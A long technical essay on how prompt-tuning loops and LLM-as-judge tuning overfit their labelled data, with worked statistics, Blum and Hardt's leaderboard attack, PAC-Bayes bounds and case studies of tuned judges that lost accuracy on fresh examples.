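The numbers in brackets count the ways to win six, seven, eight, nine and ten of the flips. The chance of a tie, which the loop rejects, is 0.246. Sun and colleagues use the same calculation as a significance test. The basic loop accepts a win by six to four, although its p-value in that test is 0.377, which is almost no evidence of an improvement.

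An odd number of discordant pairs can't produce a tie, so an edit with no real effect then has a 50% chance of winning. If such an edit changes each verdict with probability 10%, the number of discordant pairs varies around ten and the overall chance of winning is about 44%. An edit that changes 10% of verdicts and lowers true accuracy by one point still has about a 32% chance of beating the incumbent.

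Suppose the team collected 100 fresh labels in every round and scored both versions on them. A worthless edit with ten discordant pairs would have a 0.377 chance of being kept, so 50 such edits would produce about 19 false commits. Even a test that let through only 5% of worthless edits would produce 2.5 on average, with a 92% chance of at least one. Fresh labels would stop the inflation from building up, because the team would rescore the incumbent each round and its earlier luck would not carry over. But the loop would still keep worthless edits, and 50 rounds would take 5,000 expert labels.

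The actual loop reuses its 100 labels, so an incumbent that has been lucky on them is harder to beat, and the probability of 0.377 doesn't simply repeat. A worthless edit that changes 10% of verdicts corrects a quarter of the incumbent's mistakes (5% out of 20%) and spoils one in 16 of its correct verdicts (5% out of 80%). When the incumbent has 80 right and 20 wrong, the edit corrects five and spoils five on average. Once luck has raised the incumbent to 88 right and 12 wrong, such an edit corrects only three and spoils 5.5 on average, and the edit's chance of winning falls from 44% to about 13%.

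Completely new prompts face a similar obstacle. If all versions are equally good and their scores are independent, the candidate in round t is committed only if it has the highest score of the t + 1 versions so far. Ignoring ties, the probability of this is 1/(t + 1). Over 50 rounds, this adds up to about 3.5 false commits instead of 19. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), a paper on leaderboards for machine-learning competitions, makes the same point more generally. Each new record makes the next one less likely, so the number of records grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts.

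Even a few false commits can inflate the score a lot. Scoring 50 independent candidates one at a time in a loop produces the same winner as scoring them all at once, with the same 9 points of inflation from luck. The inflated score also makes the loop likely to reject real improvements. A new prompt with a true accuracy of 85% would beat a recorded score of 89% only about one time in ten.

All this depends on the incumbent's score staying fixed. Many language models choose their words partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature, so they can give different verdicts on the same conversation. Rescoring the incumbent in every round removes any lucky gain from that randomness, but not any gain from which conversations are in the set. The next candidate then has a lower score to beat, and the loop can keep replacing one version with another that is no better, which is called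 churn.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) reports churn in small Qwen2.5 models solving school arithmetic problems. The temperature was 0.7, the development set had 40 problems, and no large improvement was available. A loop that kept every higher-scoring prompt averaged 13 to 21 changes per run, depending on model size. In a setting where the prompt hardly affected accuracy, the same rule kept almost no changes. Saving the current prompt's score instead of measuring it again would prevent this churn, but would also preserve any lucky score. Averaging several runs of both prompts reduces the randomness itself, but takes more compute.

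### Candidates built from earlier results

In the selection example, the agent made 50 separate edits to one starting prompt, and the best appeared to be 87% accurate. A ratchet instead edits the current incumbent each time, so every later version starts with the chance gains of the edits already kept. If edits correct and spoil verdicts at the same rates as above, a rough calculation puts the recorded score above 90% after 50 rounds, even though every version's true accuracy is 80%. This is a mild form of adaptive reuse, because the incumbent's wording depends on past scores even if the proposer has no memory of them.

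A proposer that does remember the scores can inflate them much further. Blum and Hardt demonstrate this with an attack on a leaderboard whose labels are hidden:

1. Submit k lists of random guesses, one guess per label.
2. Note the score of each list.
3. Discard every list that scored below half.
4. For each label, take the majority vote of the remaining lists, and submit the result.

The 100 support conversations, half of which are passes, illustrate why this works. A list of random verdicts gets 50 right on average, with a standard error of 5. The lists that get more than 50 right average about 54, so each is right on a labelled conversation about 54% of the time. A majority vote of 25 such lists is right on the labelled conversations about 65% of the time. On new conversations, the individual lists and the majority vote are still right only half the time on average.

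| Random lists scored | Best single list | Majority vote | Majority vote on fresh labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 65% | 50% |
| 100 | 63% | 71% | 50% |
| 400 | 65% | 87% | 50% |

Picking the best list from a larger set soon adds little inflation, because the inflation grows roughly with √(log k / n), where n is the number of labels. The majority vote inflates the score more because it uses the information in every list it keeps. Each of these lists has an advantage of about 1/√n. Their combined advantage grows in proportion to the number of votes, while their random variation grows only with its square root. The inflation from the majority vote therefore grows roughly with √(k/n) until the score nears 100%.

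Blum and Hardt proved that the attack achieves this rate, and tried it with 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the leaderboard score. The reported score rose steadily with the number of submissions, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed near 50%. Smith and Ullman's lecture slides, *Adaptive Data Analysis* (2025), describe a variant that weights each guesser by how far its score was from 50%, and reverses the guesses of those that scored below 50%. With 1,000 labels and 100 queries, the combined guesses score about 10 points above their true accuracy. The best of 100 random guessers would score only about 4 points too high.

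Nobody tunes an evaluator by submitting random verdicts, but an agent with a log of 50 edits may well combine the ones that raised the score, including some that the loop rejected for falling short of the record. If those edits were worthless, the agent would be combining their chance gains, much as the majority vote does. An agent that learned only whether each candidate had set a new record would have far less to combine. Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, and Sun and colleagues' method, REUSE, are both based on this idea, and a later section covers them.

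Ordinary loops seem to overfit far less than the attack. Sun and colleagues ran a loop in which a language model revised a program for classifying types of forest. The loop ran for 200 rounds with up to eight candidates per round, and it always kept the candidate with the largest gain. With 2,000 evaluation examples, the final version was truly 7.04 points better than the first, and the optimism gap was 0.43 points. With 10,000 examples, the gap was 0.15 points. Most of the kept changes were real improvements, but using more examples hardly reduced the number of false commits. Across 30 runs, there were 75 with the smaller set (19% of the changes kept) and 71 with the larger (17%). A loop with a small optimism gap can therefore still keep some useless changes. The customer-support team has only 100 labels, a twentieth of the smaller set. If the gap shrinks with the square root of the number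 of labels, 100 labels would give a gap of about 2 points, though that is a long extrapolation from one task.

Evidence also comes from data analysis. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models simulated experiments in which a treatment had no effect. Each model revised its analysis over ten rounds, seeing the estimated effect every time, and chose which analysis to report. The reported 95% confidence interval should wrongly show an effect 5% of the time, but did so 11.1% of the time. The rate was 7.5% for the models' first analyses, made before they had seen any outcomes, so reusing the outcomes raised the error rate by about half. When the models had to fix the analysis of each batch of data before seeing its outcomes, the rate was 6.8%. The experiment can't separate the effect of revising the analysis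 in response to results from the effect of choosing which analysis to report, because the models did both.

### A biased estimate or a wrong metric

In all these examples, the metric may be exactly right. The team wants its evaluator to agree with the expert, and the score measures that agreement. The only problem is that the score on these 100 conversations overestimates the score on all conversations. If the team labels a few hundred more conversations from the same source and runs the final version on them, the 89% should fall back to about 80%.

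When the metric is wrong, however, the score stays high on fresh labels of the same kind. The evaluator that passed everything would be 85% accurate on any sample with 15% failures, yet it would catch none of them. Similarly, the false instruction that Melcer and colleagues found in one of their best prompts also raised accuracy on the test set.

Gaps in the labelled examples can also let the score rise when the evaluator hasn't improved. ZayxShawn notes that a better acceptance rule can't detect improvements that the development set doesn't cover. If all the labelled conversations are in English, adding more English ones or using a stricter rule won't reveal that an edit made the evaluator worse in Spanish. To detect that, the team would have to label some Spanish conversations.

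## What prompt-tuning experiments show about lost gains

When researchers score the original and tuned prompts on a test set, the tuned prompt usually keeps some of its development gain, often between a third and three quarters. In a few experiments, it scores lower than the original.

### A large gain measured on 24 tasks

In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) tuned an agent that answers questions from a fixed collection of news articles and writes a report with citations. The agent has two prompts, one for planning and writing and one for searching, and GEPA rewrote both. Each report gets a score from 0 to 1. A report with a wrong answer gets 0, and one with a right answer gets a weighted average of four marks for its citations: whether the links work, whether the sources are relevant, whether they support the claims, and whether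 the numbering is correct. Language models judge relevance and support.

Questions about the same article can share facts, so Lumer and colleagues put all the questions on a topic into the same set. They had 24 training tasks on 12 topics, 24 development tasks on another 12, and 500 test tasks on 254 more.

The development score rose from 0.672 to 0.874, but the test score rose only from 0.702 to 0.781. The 95% confidence interval for the test gain is 0.051 to 0.107, so the new prompt was better than the original. It scored higher on 287 of the test tasks and lower on 147. But reporting the development gain would have overstated the improvement by a factor of 2.6.

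They repeated the search with two more random seeds:

| Run | Development gain | Test gain | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.202 | 0.079 | 39% |
| Second | 0.290 | 0.130 | 45% |
| Third | 0.147 | 0.112 | 76% |

On average, half of the development gain remained on the test set. The third run had the smallest development gain but did better than the first on the test set.

The same language-model judges gave all these scores, so a prompt that merely suited those judges would still show a gain on fresh tasks. To check for this, Lumer and colleagues rescored 12 test tasks with a judge from another company and found a gain of 0.129, compared with 0.069 from the original judges on the same tasks. This suggests the gain doesn't depend on the original judges, but 12 tasks is very few.

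### The answer list that added nothing

Nearly half the words in the first run's winning prompt were in a list of training questions, with their answers and the addresses of the source pages. Lumer and colleagues found no sign that this list affected the score, though it seems an obvious explanation for the lost gain.

First they ran both prompts on the 24 training questions, where the list should have helped most. The new prompt gained 0.090, about the same as on unfamiliar topics, and both prompts got 92% of the answers right. Then they wrote 96 new questions about the training articles. The new prompt gained 0.071 on articles whose answers were in the list and 0.154 on the others. With 48 questions in each group, that difference could easily be chance. Some of the listed answers didn't match the dataset's own.

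Memorisation was already an unlikely cause because the training and development questions shared no topics. The list held answers to training questions, so even a useful list could hardly have raised the development score.

Lumer and colleagues blame luck in selection instead, and a rough calculation supports this. Their results imply that the difference between the two prompts varies from task to task with a standard deviation of about 0.32, so the standard error of a gain measured on 24 tasks is 0.32/√24, or about 0.065. The first run scored six new candidates on the development set, and the best of six equally good candidates would appear about 1.27 standard errors, or 0.08, better than it was. The actual gap was 0.12, and chance could explain the difference. The gaps also varied from 0.03 to 0.16 between runs, which suggests luck, since a lasting defect in the method would probably produce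 about the same gap each time.

The surviving gain seems to come from a few simple rules in the prompt: put the answer first, attach one citation to each claim, check that the page supports the claim, and cite only pages in the collection. When Lumer and colleagues deleted the answer list and kept the rules, the prompt retained 0.047 of a 0.083 gain on 100 test tasks. Neither the 0.047 nor the 0.036 that was lost is clearly different from zero, so this experiment doesn't establish how much the rest of the prompt contributed.

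### Feedback as a single number

In the main experiment, GEPA's proposer received a separate comment on each part of the score for the training tasks, including the judges' reasons for marking down the weakest citations. Lumer and colleagues also tested a version that replaced those comments with one aggregate number. They ran each version twice and scored the resulting prompts on 120 test tasks. With separate comments, the test score rose by an average of 0.075. With the single number, the development score still rose by 0.040, but the test score fell by 0.021.

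They conclude that gains transfer because of detailed feedback. This is plausible, because the proposer can't tell from a score of 0.6 whether the links were broken or the sources were off topic. But two runs are weak evidence. In one of the single-number runs the search accepted no change, so nearly all of the average loss must come from the other, which would have lost about 0.04, with a standard error of about 0.03. It is safer to conclude that the search found nothing useful than that it did harm.

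Other changes to the feedback mattered less. Scoring on a coarse three-level scale gave a test gain of 0.079, and averaging three rounds of judging gave 0.059 but required three times as much judging.

### Examples fixed and examples broken

In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) studied a wider range of tasks, covering law, general knowledge, instruction following, competition maths and privacy. GPT-5 rewrote prompts for two smaller models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini, over at most three rounds. Across the 17 runs that ended with an edited prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the development set and 5.2 points on the test set, so the test gain was about two thirds of the development gain.

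The sets were small, mostly 14 to 32 development examples and 30 to 66 test examples, and the results varied a lot. In 6 of the 17 runs, the test gain was larger than the development gain. The average gap of 2.7 points has a standard error of about 2 points, so it could be due to chance.

Selection may not be the main cause of the gap either. Eight of the runs returned the last version, whatever its score, and the other nine returned the edited version with the best development score. Calculated from the results of each run, the first group's gains were 7.8 points on development and 3.4 on test, and the second group's were 8.0 and 6.7. If the gap came mainly from selecting versions that had scored well by luck, the second group should have lost more. The groups differ in models and tasks, so the comparison is loose. But from the second round on, GPT-5 also read the development examples that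 its last edit had affected, which could produce a gap without any selection.

Mitra and Mahmud's main interest is in what an average hides. For each edit they split the discordant pairs into examples it fixed and examples it broke. Here are three of their test results:

| Task and model | Fixed | Broken | Net change | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following, GPT-4.1 Mini | 12 | 2 | +10 | 42 |
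| Hearsay, GPT-4.1 Mini | 7 | 6 | +1 | 49 |
| General knowledge, GPT-4o-mini | 31 | 23 | +8 | 393 |

The hearsay task asks whether a statement counts as hearsay under US law. Development accuracy rose from 76% to 96%, and the prompt gained a careful six-step procedure, but on the test set the new prompt fixed seven answers and broke six. If an edit had no real effect on accuracy but switched 13 answers between right and wrong, it would fix at least seven of them half the time. On the instruction-following task, such an edit would fix at least 12 of 14 only 0.6% of the time.

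Most of these changes seem to come from the edits rather than from randomness in the model. When Mitra and Mahmud ran an unchanged prompt twice on the 42 instruction-following examples, one result changed, compared with ten when the prompt for the same model was edited.

They also tested whether it helps to tell the proposer which examples its last edit fixed and broke. On the hearsay task, this reduced the number of training examples whose results changed per round from 5.2 to 3.1. It didn't improve test accuracy, which fell by 5.3 points with the information and 5.7 without it. Development accuracy rose by 4.8 points with the information and 2.4 without it. All ten runs started from the same first edit, so they are closer to one observation of development accuracy rising while test accuracy falls than to ten independent ones.

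Results on individual examples can also reveal mistakes that no edit fixes. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, the task was to decide whether a source supports a claim. The original prompt and every alternative got the same 49 of 120 test examples wrong, and 40 of those were supported claims that the model rejected. The search had slightly changed how readily the model accepted claims, without making it better at checking them.

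### Memorised answers

A gain can disappear because the prompt contains memorised answers, its rules are too narrow, or the winning candidate scored well by chance. Each cause produces different evidence.

Memorised answers raise the score only on examples the proposer has read. Mitra and Mahmud deliberately induced this in a separate run on 64 hearsay test questions. Tuning raised accuracy from 68.8% to 73.4% when the proposer couldn't see those questions, and to 95.3% when it could. If the proposer reads only training examples, memorisation should therefore raise the training score but not the development score.

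The answers may also be visible in the prompt. Mitra and Mahmud searched the final prompts from their main experiment for runs of eight words that also appeared in the data. Sixteen of the 19 prompts had none, and the other three had only stock phrases. Such a search misses paraphrases, and finding copied text doesn't prove that it affected the score, as Lumer's answer list illustrates.

### Rules that are too narrow

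In *TextReg*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) use an object-counting task to show how a narrow rule differs from a broad one. The instruction "List each item in the input one by one" helps with almost any question, while a rule that tomatoes count as vegetables helps only when the question mentions tomatoes. A proposer that corrects one mistake at a time tends to add narrow rules, so the prompt grows longer and each new rule applies to fewer cases.

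Fu and colleagues used TextGrad, a textual-gradient method, to tune prompts on logic puzzles with three objects, then tested them on versions with seven. Over 12 steps, the average prompt grew from 41 to 351 tokens (words or pieces of words), while accuracy on the seven-object puzzles fell from 42.0% to 39.8%. Accuracy on fresh three-object puzzles rose from 91.0% to 92.2% on one kind and from 84.5% to 89.8% on the other, so these prompts would have passed an ordinary test. A gain that holds on fresh examples of the same kind but disappears on harder or slightly different ones is the sign of a narrow rule.

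Fu and colleagues tuned the prompts on one small model and measured the seven-object scores on two others, so part of the loss may come from wording that suited the first model rather than from the change in puzzles. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) reports that effect with GEPA. GEPA's final prompts were often about twice as long as the originals and did well on DeepSeek-V3.2, the model used for tuning, but on Claude Sonnet 4.6 a hand-written prompt beat them on both benchmarks.

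Fu and colleagues' remedy, also called TextReg, has a language model sort each proposed correction as a general rule, a patch for a particular case or a change of style, and discards the last two kinds. After each rewrite, it checks whether the prompt has grown by more than 20% or become narrower, and if so asks for a shorter or more general version. Averaged over four models, accuracy was 5 to 9 points higher than with TextGrad on the five- and seven-object puzzles, but about 2 points lower on the three-object puzzles. Penalizing length alone achieved between 9% and 70% of the improvement, depending on the puzzle, so length can signal the problem but doesn't fully account for it.

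Narrow rules can also fail on the development set, if the loop hides that set from the proposer. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that ran its own prompt search on problems from AIME, a US maths competition. After it added tips for particular areas of maths, training accuracy rose from 60% to 66.7%, but development accuracy was 50.2%, slightly below the original prompt's 51.1%. The agent noted that such tips didn't generalise and began removing them.

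### Lucky winners

A prompt that wins by luck may contain no copied answers or odd rules, but its score falls when someone measures it again on new examples. The score can also fall on the same examples if the luck came from randomness in the model. In another of Li and colleagues' searches, on HotpotQA, the agent scored its best prompt again on the development set and got a result 4.2 points lower.

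A simulation can estimate how large a gain luck alone would produce. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* does this for four searches with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, using GEPA and SkillOpt. It takes the differences between the selected prompt and the original on each development example, subtracts their average so that there is no real gain, and flips their signs at random. It repeats this for as many imaginary candidates as the search tested, keeps the best, and runs the whole procedure 20,000 times. The results below are in points, and MATH-500 is a set of maths problems:

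| Search | Development gain | Median gain from luck | Luck exceeds this 5% of the time | Test gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 1.3 | 2.6 | 4.6 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 0.8 | 5.9 | 9.1 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 9.8 | 0.4 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 6.0 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 4.4 |

The SkillOpt and GEPA searches each gained 6.0 points on their development sets. Almost none of the gain remained outside the development set for SkillOpt, which tested 20 candidates on 50 examples, while most of it remained for GEPA, which tested three candidates on 100 examples.

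The simulation treats the candidates as independent, so it probably overstates the luck. It also can't detect every failure. The HotpotQA run described in the first section, which used another model, had a far larger development gain than any in the table, yet its test score fell.

### Why most gains survive in part

These failures are not the usual result. All three of Lumer's runs improved on the test set. Of the 12 prompts that improved on Mitra and Mahmud's development sets, nine also improved on the test sets, and the other three each got one fewer test example right. Agrawal and colleagues compared development and test scores across several optimizers and found the gap was smaller for the instructions GEPA writes. GEPA's average improvement was also more than twice that of MIPROv2, an older method that tunes instructions and worked examples together.

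This may seem surprising, since there are so many possible prompts that a search could in principle find one that fits any small set of labels. A branch of learning theory called PAC-Bayes partly explains it by the fact that searches mostly end at prompts that were fairly likely from the start.

Suppose someone fixes a single prompt before seeing any labels. The chance that its true error rate exceeds its error rate on m labels by more than ε is at most e^(−2mε²). Now suppose the search may end at any prompt, and we want a guarantee that covers them all, with a total failure probability of δ. We can divide δ among the prompts before seeing the labels, giving each one a share in proportion to a probability P(prompt). Setting e^(−2mε²) equal to δ × P(prompt) gives the margin

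ε = √((ln(1/P(prompt)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

The less likely a prompt was in advance, the larger the margin it needs. These probabilities come from a distribution P, called the prior. A language model can supply the prior because it assigns a probability to any text.

PAC-Bayes extends this reasoning to a random choice among prompts. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, give the standard form:

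true error ≤ error on the labels + √((KL + ln(m/δ)) / 2m)

KL measures how far the final choice is from the prior. For a single prompt, it is ln(1/P(prompt)). In this form, the bound limits the error averaged over the random choice of prompt.

The guarantee holds for any search method, even one that used the same labels hundreds of times. It assumes that the labelled examples are independent random draws from the population the team cares about, and that the prior is fixed without using those labels. A team can use data to shape the prior if it uses separate examples or corrects for the overlap.

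Madras and colleagues tested the idea on classifying online comments as hate speech, with 150 to 300 examples. They described the task to the language model that supplied the prior, then searched for the prompt with the lowest bound. The search found "Is this hate speech?", which had an error rate of 13.1% on the labels and 11.2% on the test set. Its bound, at 90% confidence, was 46.8%. A search for accuracy alone found a much longer question, with an error rate of 8.7% on the labels but 14.1% on the test set, and a bound above 100%. The theory predicts this pattern, though the differences in test error are within sampling error.

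An error bound of 46.8% rules out higher error rates, but Madras and colleagues accept that it isn't low enough to be useful. They note that in 2023 Akinwande and colleagues obtained bounds within a few points of the true error, using far more data.

Longer prompts widen the margin. The short question above has ln(1/P) of 17.4, so with 100 labels and 95% confidence the standard formula gives a margin of 35 points. Suppose the customer-support evaluator's prompt has 300 words and each word adds 2 to ln(1/P), for a total of 600. The margin is then 174 points, which is uninformative because accuracy only ranges from 0 to 100%. Reducing it to 10 points would take about 31,000 labels. For a prompt that is already fixed, 100 fresh labels give a margin of 12 points by the first formula, which has no prior term. The theory helps explain why short, natural prompts overfit less than one might fear,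 but a team that wants to know its evaluator's accuracy should collect fresh labels.

### A prompt chosen without a development score

If development scores are so noisy, it may sometimes be better to overrule them. Li and colleagues let their agent do this. After 16 candidates on the AIME problems, a simple baseline prompt was still among the best on the development set. The agent then wrote a new prompt that combined parts of earlier ones and left out the additions it blamed for overfitting. It submitted this prompt without scoring it on the development set, and the prompt got 52.0% on the test set, against 49.3% for the candidate with the best development score.

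Li and colleagues suggest that the agent's accumulated understanding was a more reliable guide than the scores. The evidence for this is very weak. The test ran 30 problems five times each, and the difference was 78 correct answers against 74. Even if all 150 answers were independent, each score would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and repeated attempts at the same problem are not independent. Li and colleagues also picked this single case to illustrate the agent's behaviour. The new prompt still depended on the development labels, because the agent had used 16 rounds of results to decide what to leave out.

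## How an evaluator overfits its labels, and what follows

An overfitted evaluator, like any overfitted prompt, performs worse than its score suggests, and the team then misjudges every system it grades with that evaluator.

### One round of tuning

The customer-support evaluator starts with 80 verdicts that match the expert's and 20 that don't. In a typical round of tuning, the agent looks for the reason behind each of the 20 disagreements, adds rules or examples to the prompt, runs the evaluator again and counts the matches. People find real faults this way. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* suggests concentrating on known errors after the first two rounds and searching for more examples like them, with some random sampling to catch new ones. But it also advises calculating error rates only on unseen data. That advice is sound because several kinds of edit raise agreement on the labelled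 examples without improving the evaluator's judgement.

An exception written for a single case can raise the score more than it raises real accuracy. In one of the 20 conversations, a customer asks for a manager and then says not to bother, and the expert passes the assistant for not handing over. The agent adds a rule that a withdrawn request needs no handover, and the score rises by one point. If one conversation in 500 contains a withdrawn request, the rule improves accuracy across the population by at most 0.2 points. Ten exceptions like this would take the score from 80 to 90 but add at most two points of real accuracy, and less if the rules cause errors elsewhere.

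An evaluator may still disagree with many of its labels after a new rule fixes a common mistake. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) tried four prompts for a judge of database queries. Two of them each corrected 93 of 98 false alarms of one kind, but with all four prompts, the judge's agreement with the labels on the full set of 234 cases stayed below that of a judge built on another model.

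Copying examples into the prompt is a more direct way to overfit. If the agent pastes in five of the 20 conversations with the expert's verdicts, the evaluator will almost certainly get those five right next time. The score rises to 85 even if no other verdict changes. Examples from a separate training set avoid this problem, but their effect varies. In *Who judges the judges?* (2026), adding five labelled examples per criterion raised agreement by 5 to 12 points for three small models. A fourth model had no net gain, because agreement rose by 44 points on one criterion and fell by 30 on another.

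Some evaluators give a numerical score, and the team picks the threshold above which an output passes. Shahidi and colleagues measured how much this choice matters for a judge of code changes. The untuned judge had a Scott's pi of 0.33 on the test set with a threshold chosen on the training examples. The same scores gave 0.42 with the threshold that best fitted the test labels. About 30% of the training examples were failures, compared with 15% of the test examples, so the two sets may need different thresholds, and the difference may not be due only to luck.

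In an extreme case, agreement with human ratings can rise after an edit destroys the evaluator. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a loop that tuned a judge to rate code quality from 1 to 5. One edit replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped returning ratings, and the scoring program silently recorded a 3 each time. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because a constant 3 was closer to the human ratings than the original judge's 4s and 5s. The loop kept the edit, and only a human audit caught it.

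Wahi also reports testing six successive prompts for a judge of this kind on 54 directories of code. With the first prompt, the judge matched 25 of the 54 reference ratings. The next four prompts added tighter definitions, limits on the score for known defects, and checking steps, and the judge matched 24, 25, 24 and 23. The sixth made the judge write its reasons before its score, and it matched 28. Wahi concludes that constraining the order of the output works better than adding rules. The evidence for this is thin, because even if the last change corrected five ratings and spoiled none, the p-value would be about 0.06. However, the average error also fell, from 0.72 to 0.57.

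The prompt matched 80% of the ratings on the 15 directories used for tuning, but 51.9% on all 54. That implies about 41% on the other 39, a drop of roughly three standard errors. Senior engineers rated the 15 directories, while a language model tuned to imitate them rated the other 39, so the drop reflects both overfitting and the change of grader.

### The faithfulness judge

A better test keeps the graders the same and runs several models with one prompt. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues did this in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026), which studies how faithfully language models turn simple facts into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian. Some facts were true, some altered and some fictional. A judge rated each sentence from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the given facts, whether or not those facts were true.

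The researchers labelled 540 sentences themselves, with the judge's scores hidden, and repeatedly revised the judge's prompt to match those labels. They used the model DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview for this. After freezing the prompt, they labelled another 108 sentences and ran it on both sets with DeepSeek and three other models, one of them at two levels of reasoning effort. The kappa below is weighted, so a disagreement of several points counts for more than one of a single point:

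| Judge | Kappa, 540 tuning labels | Kappa, 108 held-out labels | Exact matches, tuning | Exact matches, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.776 | 0.755 | 67.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 0.744 | 0.739 | 66.7% | 69.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 65.7% | 71.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low effort | 0.700 | 0.750 | 65.4% | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 | 54.8% | 48.1% |

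Kochelka and colleagues think DeepSeek's drop on the held-out sentences suggests overfitting. If those sentences were harder, the other judges should have done worse too, but their exact matches rose by about 3 to 6 points. Only DeepSeek's results had guided the revisions, so only its tuning score should be inflated by selecting revisions that scored well by luck.

The final prompt more likely fitted DeepSeek's particular mistakes on the 540 sentences than merely encoded their answers. It does contain some narrow instructions, such as how to read the relation "riverFlowingThrough", and eight worked examples, seven of which get full marks. But if these details had merely encoded the answers, they would probably have helped the other models on those sentences too.

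Sampling error is a serious alternative explanation for the drop in agreement. Exact matches fell by 6.7 points, which is only about 1.3 standard errors. Kappa fell by 0.205, or about 2.3 standard errors, based on a rough calculation that treats kappa like a correlation and gives a standard error of 0.09 for the difference between the two sets. This is moderate evidence of a real drop, but the approximation is poor when most sentences get the top score. DeepSeek's scores also vary from run to run. When it scored the 540 sentences again, 11% of its scores changed and kappa went from 0.592 to 0.568. Noise of that size could explain part of the drop in kappa, but not all of it.

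Label quality could also matter. Each sentence has one final label, and the researchers extended their guidelines while grading the first set, then revised its labels. But any resulting difference between the sets should have affected all the judges. Overfitting remains the most likely explanation for much of the fall. Running the original, untuned prompt on both sets would test this more directly.

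The size of the measured effect depended on the judge. Altered facts lowered faithfulness by 0.049 points on the five-point scale with Kimi as the judge, and by 0.177 with DeepSeek. A team that had only DeepSeek and the 540 labels would have reported an effect more than three times as large, and an overall agreement figure would not have revealed the problem.

### AutoRefine's safeguards

AutoRefine, the system that Shahidi and colleagues built for judges of code changes, has several defences against overfitting. In each of up to five rounds, it runs the judge on about 125 training examples. A language model reads the judge's reasoning on every disagreement with the labels and proposes edits, in which each new reason to fail a change must come with a reason to pass one. Without this rule, a list of missed failures would tend to produce a judge that rejects nearly everything. A second call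 to the model applies the edits within a length limit. AutoRefine also uses the training examples to set the threshold, a separate selection set to choose which version to keep, and a test set to measure that version.

The main experiment used 297 code changes written by an AI agent and labeled using software tests that the judge could not see. The judge compared each change with the one engineers had made for the same task. The experiment used 127 changes for training, 85 for selection and 85 for testing.

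Tuning raised pi on the test set from 0.36 to 0.60. The gain rests on few verdicts, because only 13 of the 85 test changes were failures and the tuned judge got about six more changes right overall. It caught about eight failures, up from six or seven, and wrongly failed about four good changes instead of eight. A better threshold alone could not have produced this gain, since the original judge reached only 0.42 with the best possible one. When the original judge used its threshold from training, a significance test on the changes where the two judges disagreed gave p-values of 0.013 or less in all three repetitions. Because the repetitions used the same 85 changes, they are evidence that the judge is stable, not three independent confirmations of the gain.

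A second judge, which gave only a pass or fail, improved less. Its pi rose from 0.46 to 0.54. It caught three or four more failures, but the share of its rejections that were correct fell from 80% to 53%.

Shahidi and colleagues also recalibrated a deployed judge for an agent that makes code run faster. Changes that had landed were labeled as passes, and changes their owners had abandoned were labeled as fails. On 17 recent changes not used in training or selection, pi rose from 0.16 to 0.51 (95% confidence interval for the gain, 0.00 to 0.74), and correct verdicts rose from 10 to 13. On 16 older changes, pi fell from 0.50 to −0.02, and correct verdicts fell from 12 to 8.

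The researchers attribute the fall to a change in the agent's work. Twelve of the 16 older changes came from three workflows that produced only 3 of the 17 recent ones. A judge can generalise well to new examples of one kind and still fail on another kind, so the new judge may simply have adapted to its new material. Overfitting may also have inflated the old judge's score. Shahidi and colleagues say in one place that it was tuned on the older pipeline, and in another that it was tuned on the older changes themselves. If those changes included the 16, its score of 0.50 was not a fair baseline.

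*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026) used far fewer labels. The researchers built a judge for an AstraZeneca research assistant, and five experts scored the assistant's answers to 30 questions on four qualities. The researchers took worked examples for the judge's prompt from 20 questions and checked the judge on the other 10. On those 10, its agreement with the experts rose from 0.800 to 0.862, where a judge that was half a point off on every score would get 0.5. Ten questions have 40 scores in total, so the gain is equivalent to five scores moving half a point closer to the experts'.

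Granqvist and colleagues report only one tuned version, which leaves little room for luck in selecting a prompt. But the 10 questions were not fully independent, because all 30 had already been used to choose the judge's model from four candidates. The 30 also came from a pool of 100 questions made by rewording 20 originals, so versions of the same question could appear in both sets. A gain on such a small check is encouraging, but it can't support a precise claim about the judge's accuracy. AutoRefine's separate test set of 85 provides stronger evidence, even with only 13 failures.

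### Faulty labels

Granqvist's experts also disagreed with one another. One expert marked 1 of 30 answers as failing to stay within the assistant's intended scope, and another marked 13. The judge was tuned to a majority vote, which hid these differences.

If five of the customer-support team's 100 labels are wrong, a perfect evaluator scores 95. The loop will replace it with any version that scores 96, and that version must reproduce at least one of the mistakes. Random labelling errors mostly add noise, but a repeated error can lead the evaluator to follow a false rule.

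Wahi describes how this happened to an agent that reviewed contracts. A program converted human reviewers' feedback into labels, and marked a clause as compliant whenever a certain phrase was missing from its metadata. One contract lacked compulsory tax clauses, but the program labelled it compliant. When the agent correctly reported the missing clauses, the judge counted this as a false alarm. The loop then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt, which improved the score but made the agent worse.

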